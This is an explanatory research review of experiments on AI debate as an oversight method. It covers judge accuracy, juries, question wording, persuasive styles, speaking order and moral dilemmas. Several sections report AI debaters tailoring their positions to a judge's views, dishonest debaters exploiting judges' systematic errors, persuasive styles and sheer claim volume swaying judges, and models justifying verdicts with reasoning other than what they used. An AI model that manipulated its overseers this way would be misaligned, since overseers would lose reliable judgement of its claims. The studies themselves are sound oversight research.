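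One of the claims is that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. This claim is controversial, because many people disagree about it, and their general opinion of masks could easily affect how they judged it. It can still have an answer key, because laboratory measurements can settle it. "Should schools require masks?" is instead a contested question, because no measurement can determine how much inconvenience to impose on children for a given reduction in risk.

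The table gives the judges' accuracy before and after each kind of session.

| Judges' prior belief | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Sceptics started almost as accurate as people with mainstream views, and debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. General beliefs mattered much more in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, who wrote each false statement to fit the false general belief. But a person's opinion of vaccines does not determine how long they think droplets stay in the air.

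Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points in the mainstream group and 4.7 among the sceptics, though the smaller lead could be due to chance. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5% of the mainstream group's final answers were right, compared with 60.9% of the sceptics'. Perhaps people who distrust official advice are also slower to trust a confident AI system.

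The comparison has a weakness, because the debate judges had more practice and were more carefully selected. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then invited 51 of the 68 judges back for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Their accuracy beforehand was only about two points higher, so selection may not explain much of the final ten-point gap. But it could still matter if thoughtful people learn more from a debate.

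### AI judges have had mixed results

Rahman and colleagues also had AI models judge the COVID-19 claims. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as the human judges. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers told it to take on the background and beliefs of a human participant and told the debaters about this persona. But the debaters were also GPT-4o, so this experiment did not test whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

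The researchers tested only AI judges on a second set of claims, about climate change. About 80% of these claims were true, so a judge could have reached that accuracy by always answering "true". Correct consultants raised the AI judges' accuracy and incorrect ones lowered it sharply, while the results with debate were more stable. These findings do not show whether debate helps people judge climate claims.

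AI judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues often had the relevant facts already. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance, and that of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of the small models' difficulty came from the order of the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second.

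Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. In three of the five pairings, debate improved the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mostly by helping the judge reject incorrect solutions.

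In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this. The judge also checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken, and reported the critic's disagreement as testimony. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and they do not claim that the pattern extends to tasks that a program cannot check. A judge can test a critic's counterexample to a piece of code by working through it, but may have no comparable way to test a critic's claim that an agent's omission was deceptive.

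### Would a jury be harder to fool?

The best human result in the experiment by Carro and colleagues came from weighting three judges' votes by their confidence. This method was right for 47 of the 72 trios (65.3%), only two more than a simple majority vote. The judges in each trio had never met or voted together. Voting plausibly helps, but the extra gain from weighting the votes could easily be chance.

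Voting can improve on individual judgement if judges are right more often than not and err independently (the Condorcet jury theorem). If each judge is right 57.6% of the time, a majority of three is right 61% of the time and a majority of seven 66%. But if each judge is right 44% of the time, a majority of three is right 41% of the time. The experiment showed a similar pattern. With weighted votes, trios in which most members had started with the true general belief reached 86.1% accuracy, while trios in which most had started with the false one reached 44.4%.

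Discussion did not make the human judges more accurate. After reading a debate, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

There is also a theoretical argument for juries. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), as reported by Carro and colleagues, argues that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk. Suppose each of three judges misjudges 10% of claims. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8% of claims, compared with 10% if they all make the same mistakes.

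However, a trained debater may steer debates towards the few claims that fool a majority. Carro and colleagues did not test this, because they did not train their debaters against the judges and gave them fixed statements to defend. Their results show how juries do on average against debaters that were not trained to look for their weaknesses.

The experiment gives some support to the case for diversity. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member AI panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panels mixed five different models. It slightly lowered accuracy when every member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop could be due to chance. The mixed panels also had members with different demographic personas, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped. Forcing three copies of Claude to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

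### What accuracy cannot measure

Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at Oxford, objected in Quanta Magazine that the tests had clearly right or wrong answers, while other questions are "very gray". The experimenters chose questions with clear answers on purpose. Michael and colleagues used only questions that every annotator with unlimited reading time had answered correctly. Rahman and colleagues told the model that screened their claims to exclude vague ones.

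Some vague claims got through anyway. One is that "stealth transmissions play only a minor role in COVID-19's spread". Suppose two judges agree that people without symptoms cause 30% of infections. They could still disagree about whether 30% is minor. The answer key has only one label for the claim, so one of them is scored as wrong, just like a judge who misread the evidence. On such claims, the more accurate judges may just be those who draw the line for "minor" where the dataset's makers did.

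Parrish and colleagues let judges abstain in the two-turn experiment. When the scoring strongly rewarded caution, judges abstained 20% to 26% of the time. Every question had a right answer, so abstaining could only mean that the judge was unsure. The experiment therefore could not show whether judges would recognise a question with no right answer.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. In a borderline case, such as the man of 181 centimetres, there may be no such information to give.

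Without an answer key, experimenters could still count how many judges change their minds, but this can be misleading. In the same experiment, 43% of people changed their answer after a consultancy and 25% did after a debate, so consultancy had the greater effect by that measure. Experimenters needed the answer key to see that about as many people switched to a wrong answer as to the right one after consultancy, while most changes after debate were corrections.

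## How far does framing move the verdict?

Framing a case means choosing how to present it without changing the facts. It covers the wording of the question, the order and framework of the case, and the style of the arguments. The best measurements so far are of style. In an experiment from October 2026, a debater who adopted a persuasive style gained 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it defended the right answer or the wrong one. Much of the evidence on wording comes from AI judges that had no debate to read, and studies of speaking order have produced conflicting results about which position helps.

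### The wording of the question

People tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 1999 estimate of around 10% for the size of this tendency in surveys. A judge who had it would be a little too ready to vote yes on "Did the agent deceive its user?" and on the same question with a "not" in it.

Language models also tend to favour one answer, but it isn't always "yes". Braun tried nearly 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts and found that models leaned towards "no" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

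Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 AI judges opposite questions about the same material, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A judge that gave the same answer to both questions contradicted itself. GPT-5-mini did this 5.7% of the time, GPT-5 5.8%, and the smallest Llama model 66%. Coin tosses would produce contradictions half the time. The models often gave flawed reasoning for their incompatible answers.

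A contradiction reveals an error even if nobody knows the correct answer. When a text must be either toxic or non-toxic, a judge that gives the same answer to "Is this toxic?" and "Is this non-toxic?" has answered one of them wrongly. A judge that contradicts itself this way on 6% of texts therefore gets at least 3% of its answers wrong. The true error rate may be much higher, because a judge can also be consistently wrong.

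High average accuracy can hide this weakness. If a judge answers each version of a question correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will answer all 20 versions of a question correctly only 12% of the time. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine models on many phrasings of each question, some naming the right answer and others a wrong one. It found strong average accuracy but almost no robustness across the phrasings. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) found that the words "more" and "less" led models into systematic errors even on simple comparisons of numbers.

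Wording matters more when a question is close. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) summarises the effect on moral dilemmas with a short formula for the probability that a model says "yes":

*P* = σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's lean on the dilemma itself, *m* is the push from the framing, and *s* sets how sharply the probability responds to them. With *m* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, a model with no lean (θ = 0) has a 62% chance of answering "yes" under one framing and 38% under the other. If it leans strongly towards "yes" (θ = 3), the chances are 97% and 92%. θ is more likely to be near 0 for a contested question, such as who should get the last intensive-care bed, than for a question about what a log contains.

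Rewording a question sometimes changes its meaning. A judge asked whether the coding agent deceived its user, and whether it was honest, could reasonably answer no to both. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) warns that different answers to loose paraphrases are not evidence of failure, so it uses pairs of questions that differ only by a negation.

These tests asked models for an answer without a debate. A debater who defends the other answer might reduce the effect of the wording, but student tournaments show that a question can still favor one side after both sides have argued it. At the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC), each debate has two teams for the motion and two against. Judges rank the teams and give them 3, 2, 1 or 0 points, so a side with no advantage averages 1.5 points per team. For the 2023 championship, WUDC's *Motion Statistics* show the opposition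 ahead on six of the nine preliminary motions. The widest gap was 1.92 to 1.08, on the motion that friendlier ties with China are in Taiwan's interests.

Each of these motions had 64 debates. If the rankings were random, a side's average would fall between about 1.34 and 1.66 in 95% of cases. The averages for four motions fell outside that range, all in the opposition's favour. But nobody debated the reverse motion, that Taiwan should avoid friendlier ties. The advantage may therefore come from defending the stronger policy, from arguing against a motion, or from speaking after the other side.

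AI debate works only if the true answer is easier to defend, so a question that favors one side is not in itself a problem. It would be a problem if rewording the question shifted the advantage to the other side.

### Persuasive styles in detective debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that used four short detective stories with known culprits. Language models wrote debates in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side retold the facts, made its case and gave a rebuttal, and neither could invent evidence.

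The team produced 68 debates. Four were ordinary, and in the other 64 one side used a persuasive style. In half of those 64 it was the side accusing the real culprit, and in the other half it was the opponent. Each participant read one debate, without seeing the story, and chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit. A correct choice earned a 50-cent bonus. The researchers excluded 31 people, mostly for reading too fast, which left 369.

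| Style | People who judged it | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on an early fact | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Logical fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four pooled | 297 | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The pooled shift is unlikely to be due to chance, but no single style had a statistically significant effect, and the data cannot show which style works best. The longer speeches also contained an additional reason with its own supporting facts, so judges who preferred them may have been responding to evidence rather than style.

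The first speaker won 66.9% of debates when it used one of the styles and 49.7% when its opponent did. Moving the style from one side to the other changed its win rate by 17 points, and the 8.6 is half of that. Surprisingly, the first speaker did best in the ordinary debates, winning 70.8%. Only 72 people judged those, so the difference from 66.9% could easily be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that the styles helped a first speaker.

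The way the team selected its debates probably inflates the 8.6-point estimate. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one of six AI judges switched towards the side using the style and none switched away. Otherwise, they generated another version. Every speech they kept had therefore already moved an AI judge, and a typical speech in the same style would probably have less effect. Some versions may also have passed because they were more convincing for reasons unrelated to the style. The effect could still be larger in training, where a debater rewarded for winning goes through much harsher selection over thousands of debates.

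The researchers also left the other side's speeches unchanged to isolate the effect of the style, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. AI debate relies on such replies. The experiment therefore measures how far an unchallenged style can move a judge, and a capable opponent might undo some of the effect.

About 51% of the judges identified the culprit, which is no better than guessing, and accuracy was the same in the ordinary debates. As with the close moral dilemmas, framing may have had so much influence because the judges had little else on which to base a verdict.

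Few judges could tell which debates the researchers had manipulated. After the verdict, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported noticing bias, compared with 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Judges were no better at identifying the manipulated side. The 88 people who correctly named it had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may not have protected them, since some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

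Judges' confidence did not indicate their accuracy either. Those who gave one of the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time, whereas the most confident judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues were right 75% of the time. Knowing a style did not help people resist its influence. People who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who did not.

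### The effect of making more claims

A much larger set of experiments suggests that the number of claims can itself persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated the policy again.

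The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser by about 7 pence.

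The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Even after coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, the debaters trailed it by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

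The limits reduced the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants seemed largely unable to spot inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much participants felt their partner had lied or made things up.

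These conversations had no opponent, and they were mostly about policies, so a change of opinion was not necessarily a mistake. Two copies of a model debating each other can produce claims at the same rate, but the side defending a false answer could still benefit from making many claims if they took longer to refute than to make. The effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, but a judge who votes straight after a debate does so before the effect has had time to fade.

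### The order and framework of the case

In the detective debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But that side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the gap may partly be because the second pair of stories was harder. Swapping the speaking order within each story would have separated the two explanations.

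Other evidence suggests that going last helps. On the website debate.org, the side against the motion won 55% to 63% of debates, depending on whether they had three, four or five rounds. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) suggests that this is because that side often had the last word. GPT-3.5, judging debates from the same site, also favoured whichever side came second in its instructions. At the 2023 student championship, by contrast, the two teams that opened the debate outscored the two that closed it on eight of the nine preliminary motions, perhaps because they had first choice of the arguments. Developers therefore can't correct for order by subtracting a standard amount from one side's score.

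Researchers have done less to measure the effect of a case's framework. In OpenAI's early human debates, a dishonest debater could gain control by breaking the problem down in a misleading way. Of the four styles in the detective experiment, anchoring is the closest to a framework, since it keeps the judge comparing everything with one early fact, but its 9.2-point effect is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. A full test would hold the evidence constant and let each side choose how to divide up the same question.

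### Which remedies have evidence?

Word limits have the most direct support. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a limit on the critic's length stopped the judge from rewarding verbosity. Hackenburg and colleagues removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters, but they changed length and speed together, so their result does not show what a word limit would do alone. A limit makes the two sides more equal without favouring the one that is right, and it can leave too little room to explain an unfamiliar concept or a subtle error.

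Swapping the speaking order is a sound precaution, but it spreads the advantage of position evenly between the sides without removing it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), AI judges still favoured the second speaker after the researchers had swapped both sides and order. Developers can get more from a swap by running each debate in both orders and comparing the verdicts. Suppose the side with the right answer wins 80% of the time when it speaks first and 50% when it speaks second. A random order gives 65% accuracy. If two independent judges each decide one of the two orders, they agree on the right answer 40% of the time and on the wrong one 10% of the time. Matching verdicts are then 80% accurate, but half the debates produce no verdict because the judges disagree.

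An AI judge's verdict may also vary at random, even when the prompt stays the same. *Judging the Judges*, a study of 15 AI judges by Shi, Ma and colleagues, therefore measures how consistent verdicts are when the same prompt is repeated, as well as whether they change when the answers are reordered. Without the repetition, developers could mistake random variation for an effect of order.

When debaters give their speeches simultaneously, neither can reply last in a round. The OpenAI team adopted this format in its human debates but gave no figures for its effect on accuracy. The judge still has to read one speech before the other, so the format also needs a swapped reading order.

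Asking both wordings of a question is a good way to detect contradictions in a judge's answers. Hwang and colleagues found them in all 14 of their judges, and *DeFrame* (2026), which studies bias and fairness, shows that the amount of bias measured in a model depends substantially on the framing. The method doesn't show which of two contradictory answers is right. When the judge has a high standard of proof, two "yes" votes are a contradiction, but two "no" votes may not be, because a judge who is unsure should reject both a claim and its denial.

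Asking judges to explain themselves is less promising, at least with AI judges. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges compared two answers, one labelled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source. Swapping the labels changed their choices by up to 18 percentage points, but their written reasons almost never mentioned the labels, so an audit of those reasons alone would miss most of the effect.

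Liu and colleagues propose checklists, like those suggested for courts, to make judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies before voting, but nobody in their experiment used one. People who said they had relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who gave other explanations, but the gap came largely from one story. In that story, about a stolen necklace, heel marks in the carpet pointed to the thief. Of the 34 people who cited physical evidence there, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the story of a missing quarterback, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

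All of these remedies aim at a correct verdict. Holland and colleagues show that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true claims to present and how to present them.

Some student tournaments guard against lopsided motions by letting teams veto them before the debate. In Edudrift's *Motion Statistics*, 19 teams due to argue that US universities should comply with the Trump administration vetoed the motion, compared with 2 of the teams due to oppose it. Developers could similarly ask AI debaters which side they would rather take under both wordings of the question. If the debaters take the same position each time, that position is probably easier to defend, perhaps because it is true. If they choose "no" under both wordings, the wording is giving one side an advantage, and the developers should rewrite the question before anyone judges the debate.

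## What have experiments on questions without an answer key found?

In experiments on questions without an answer key, AI debaters chose positions to suit the judge, and the verdict could reverse depending on the judge's standards. Models could defend most of their moral verdicts under questioning, but training a model to argue better did not improve its moral judgement. Nearly all the judges were AI models.

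Researchers have used four main substitutes for accuracy:

- The win rate is the share of debates that a debater or a side wins. It measures persuasiveness.
- Consistency is how often the answer stays the same when researchers repeat a question or change something irrelevant, such as the order of the options.
- Quality of defence is how well an answer holds up when somebody questions the argument for it.
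- Expert agreement is how often people who know the subject choose the same answer independently.

### Do debaters argue for what they believe?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that lying means defending something you believe to be false. Most debate experiments check only whether what a debater says is false. A debater that sincerely believes a wrong answer may argue as well as an honest opponent.

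The researchers collected 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and put each one to four models five times. They treated a model's most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded every question on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. This method favours questions that are easy for the models. The examples include questions that few people would call contested, such as whether a judge should take a bribe and whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications.

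The four models debated one another in every pairing, and each debater took three turns of about 200 words. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

Before some of the debates, the researchers described the judge to a debating model and asked it to choose a side to defend. They wrote each description to clash with the model's belief. For example, a model that put duty above revenge would read that the judge was vindictive and liked vigilante justice. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

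The real judge had no such personality, because its instructions told it to be objective. The experiment therefore shows what the debaters expected to work, but not whether appealing to the judge's opinions wins debates. It still points to a risk in protocols where debaters choose their own answers, because a trained debater could open with whatever the judge already thinks. Withholding information about the judge would help at first, but a debater could learn the judge's opinions from many training verdicts.

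All four models were more persuasive when they defended the side they believed. This seems to support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. In one format, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question and chose the same answer about 85% of the time, whoever argued for it, compared with about 58% expected from coin tosses. If the judge already thinks bribery is wrong, the debater who opposes it will usually win without arguing any better. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's beliefs mattered a great deal, but they did not measure them.

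The researchers also had GPT-5 compare arguments that the same model had written for each side of a question. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though they were less likely to win. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments. These arguments may also have needed more evidence because they defended the harder side.

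### Speaking second

Carro and colleagues held both simultaneous debates and sequential ones, in which the second speaker has the last word. The judge's bias towards the second speaker appeared in the sequential debates. Each pair of models held 290 of these. Without any bias, the second speaker would win about 145, and chance would keep the number between 128 and 162 in 95% of cases. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more. The exception was OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates, so the speaking order may have had little room to affect the result.

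The format also affected how the models ranked. OpenAI's o3 came first and Claude Sonnet 4 second in both formats, but GPT-4o ranked above Gemini in simultaneous debates and slightly below it in sequential ones.

### Both sides expect to win

Debaters can misjudge their chances of winning, and researchers can detect this without an answer key or even a judge. For *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates between different models. After each of its three speeches, every debater privately estimated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two debaters' estimates should add up to about 100%.

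The average debater estimated its chance of winning at 73% at the start and 83% at the end, so the two sides' final estimates added up to about 167%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with estimates of 75% or higher. When debaters faced a copy of themselves, their average estimate rose from 64% to 75%. Even when the researchers told them their chance was exactly 50%, it rose from 50% to 57%. Asking them to consider why the opponent might win reduced the increase to about three points.

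This overconfidence would undermine a protocol that relies on debaters to concede, because a debater that overestimates its chances of winning will keep arguing even if conceding is penalized less than losing. The models in this experiment date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at judging their chances.

Prasad and Nguyen also used a jury of AI models to try to find out who had really won. The jurors disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same transcript. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, although the researchers had tried to write balanced motions.

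### Changing the judge's standard

The verdict on a contested question can depend on what the judge is told to value. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a debate system for questions on which better reasoning could overturn any position. An AI judge scores each challenge and each reply for logic and ethics, then combines the two scores using weights the researchers choose. The side with the higher total wins if its lead reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the judge records the exchange as unresolved.

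Suppose a challenge scores 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, while the reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. The challenge wins by 0.3 if only logic counts, but the reply wins by 0.5 if only ethics counts. With equal weights, the reply leads by 0.7 to 0.6, so the exchange would be unresolved if winning required a lead of 0.2.

In one experiment, an empiricist and a believer in the supernatural debated whether free will exists. The researchers ran ten debates under each judging standard, and the debaters always started from the same positions. The empiricist did better when the judge considered logic alone or logic and ethics together, but the believer did better with similar arguments when the judge considered only a duty-based ethics.

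Duty-based ethics is an odd standard for judging a claim about free will, and changing the standard unsurprisingly changed the scores. Even so, someone who saw only the verdicts, and not the standard used to reach them, might think that one debater had refuted the other.

### Questioning the argument

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tested how well a model could defend whatever verdict it had reached, and did not score the verdict itself. They used the argument schemes and critical questions that the philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued.

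The most common scheme in their experiment was value-based practical reasoning, which runs as follows:

1. I have a goal.
2. My values support this goal.
3. A certain action would achieve it.
4. Therefore, I should take that action.

For example, a model might argue that a hospital should aim to save as many years of life as possible because it values long lives. The model might then argue that giving the last intensive-care bed to the younger of two patients would achieve this, so the hospital should do it. The table condenses this scheme's critical questions from Walton, Reed and Macagno's *Argumentation Schemes* (2008).

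| Critical question | In the case of the hospital bed |
|---|---|
| Does another goal conflict with this one? | Should the hospital also give each patient an equal chance? |
| How well do the values support the goal? | Does a year in very poor health count as much as a healthy one? |
| Could another action achieve the goal? | Could another hospital take one of the patients? |
| Which action is best? | Would a transfer save more years of life than refusing someone a bed? |
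| Is the action possible? | Is the younger patient well enough to move to the unit? |
| Could harmful consequences outweigh the goal? | Would older people stop seeking treatment there? |

The researchers scored the answers on the philosopher Trudy Govier's three criteria for a good argument: its premises are acceptable (reasonable to believe), they are relevant to the conclusion, and together they give adequate grounds for it. Suppose the model has to say whether another hospital could take one of the patients. "Every other hospital is full" is not acceptable if the case description mentions a free bed nearby. "The younger patient has a promising career" is irrelevant. "Moving a patient might be risky" is acceptable and relevant, but does not give adequate grounds for ruling out a transfer.

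The test had four phases:

1. A model read a dilemma, reasoned about it, and gave a verdict with a justification.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main argument scheme and rewrote its critical questions to fit the case.
3. The original model answered the questions.
4. Claude and GPT-5.4 each scored every answer and then the defence as a whole.

Nine models went through this process on 200 dilemmas chosen because neither option was clearly better. The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence contained a failure, and people decided the remaining cases. Because failures were fairly rare, two judges assigning them at random at the observed rate would have agreed about 70% of the time.

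Most of the models' failures came from inadequate grounds or defences that did not fully answer the questions. The models rarely said anything irrelevant or unbelievable. Seven models had at least one failure in 1% to 13% of their scored defences, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had failures in 55% and Llama 3.3 in 51%. Formatting errors contributed to Llama's result. Claude was also one of the judges, but GPT-5.4 marked Claude's defences as incomplete about as often as Claude did.

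Poorly grounded defences were about as long as well-grounded ones, but used words such as "might" and "could" about 50% more often. Only 2.1% of the scored defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. More often, the model kept its verdict but added conditions when questioned.

Adding a condition weakens a model's defence of its original verdict but may improve its answer. Suppose a model says that the younger patient should have the bed. When asked about the patients' health, it adds that the older one should have it if they are likely to live longer. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one. They suggest that future tests include someone affected by the decision, who can accept or reject the concession.

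The test also gives no way to choose between two well-defended verdicts. A model that recommends a lottery for the bed could use the same scheme, with fairness as its value, and score just as highly. The researchers intended this because they wanted a standard that people with different moral views could accept.

### Reasoning one way and arguing another

Henselmans and colleagues ran the test separately on the reasoning that a model produced before its verdict and on the justification it gave afterwards. Depending on the model, the reasoning and the justification used different schemes in about 20% to 42% of dilemmas. The share of arguments from consequences rose from about 8% in the reasoning to 16% in the justifications, while value-based practical reasoning fell from 72% to 67%.

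Some of the mismatch may be noise, because a single model labelled all the schemes. Random errors are less likely to explain the shift towards consequences. The researchers think consequences are easier to defend in a short public answer.

In a debate, the judge may therefore test an argument that had little to do with how the model reached its answer. For instance, a model might choose a lottery between two patients because they have an equal claim, then tell the judge that a lottery would preserve public trust in the hospital. An opponent could win the debate by disproving the argument about trust, without addressing the model's original reason.

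The models also defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications, by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be because the researchers showed the models their reasoning again before questioning them about it. GPT-5.4 is missing from these comparisons because OpenAI encrypts its reasoning. The researchers had only summaries of Claude's and Gemini's reasoning.

### Is a well-defended answer a better one?

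*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether rewarding a model for good arguments leads it to better verdicts. The study used 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, and a logic program checked that a person in each dilemma could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight answers for each prompt. It then compared every pair of answers, and training rewarded the ones it judged better argued.

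The model was a reasonable judge of arguments before training. It compared pairs of arguments written by people, and when it preferred the same argument regardless of the order in which the two were shown, it matched human ratings 78.5% of the time. The researchers then tested its moral judgement on new material.

| Result on new questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
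| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever person tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the way the user frames a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training made the model more decisive and consistent, but it remained just as likely to side with whoever was telling the story. The model also became somewhat worse at interpreting fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to take its premises from the prompt because they are easiest to find there. If a user asks whether to forgive a sister who selfishly refused to lend money, such a model may argue firmly about forgiveness without examining whether the refusal was selfish.

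The researchers trained only one small model, once for each version of the method, though two variations gave the same overall pattern. They also trained it without an opponent to argue back. In a debate, an opponent could gain by challenging the user's framing, but that incentive would not help if both debaters accepted the framing or expected the judge to like it.

These experiments suggest that a failed defence counts against an answer more than a successful one counts in its favour. For example, if 95% of good answers and 80% of bad ones survive critical questioning, an answer that began with a 50% chance of being good has a 54% chance if it survives and a 20% chance if it fails. Critical questions are therefore better for removing answers that contradict themselves or rest on false premises than for choosing among the rest.

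### When experts disagree

Developers would like AI systems to help judge safety research, but nobody has an answer key for which proposals are best. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, agreement was 49% overall but 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues built their test from confident preferences with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that experts agree 77% of the time on the resulting 92 comparisons. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the expert's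 choice on 60% of them.

An AI model also sorted the recorded discussions by the cause of the disagreement. The right-hand column below adds a likely remedy for each.

| Cause of disagreement | Share | What might resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal. | 17% | Pointing to the passage |
| Both found the text confusing. | 6% | Rewriting the proposal |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt. | 5% | Clearer instructions |
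| One did not know about earlier work. | 9% | Citing that work |
| They had different expectations, such as how well a technique would work. | 23% | Doing the experiment |
| They weighed importance, practicality and novelty differently. | 21% | Choosing the weights |
| Other causes | 19% | Unclear |

Misreadings and missing knowledge together account for about a quarter of the disagreements. A debate could plausibly fix both, but it could not settle how much novelty should count.

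With more time, the researchers might have misread less and agreed more. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that they had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion.

Even the 77% agreement rate is hard to interpret. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and experts make independent mistakes, each expert is right about 87% of the time. But all ten researchers came from two organisations in the same field, so they may share tastes that other experts would reject. An AI model trained to match their choices would learn any such tastes along with whatever they know about good research.
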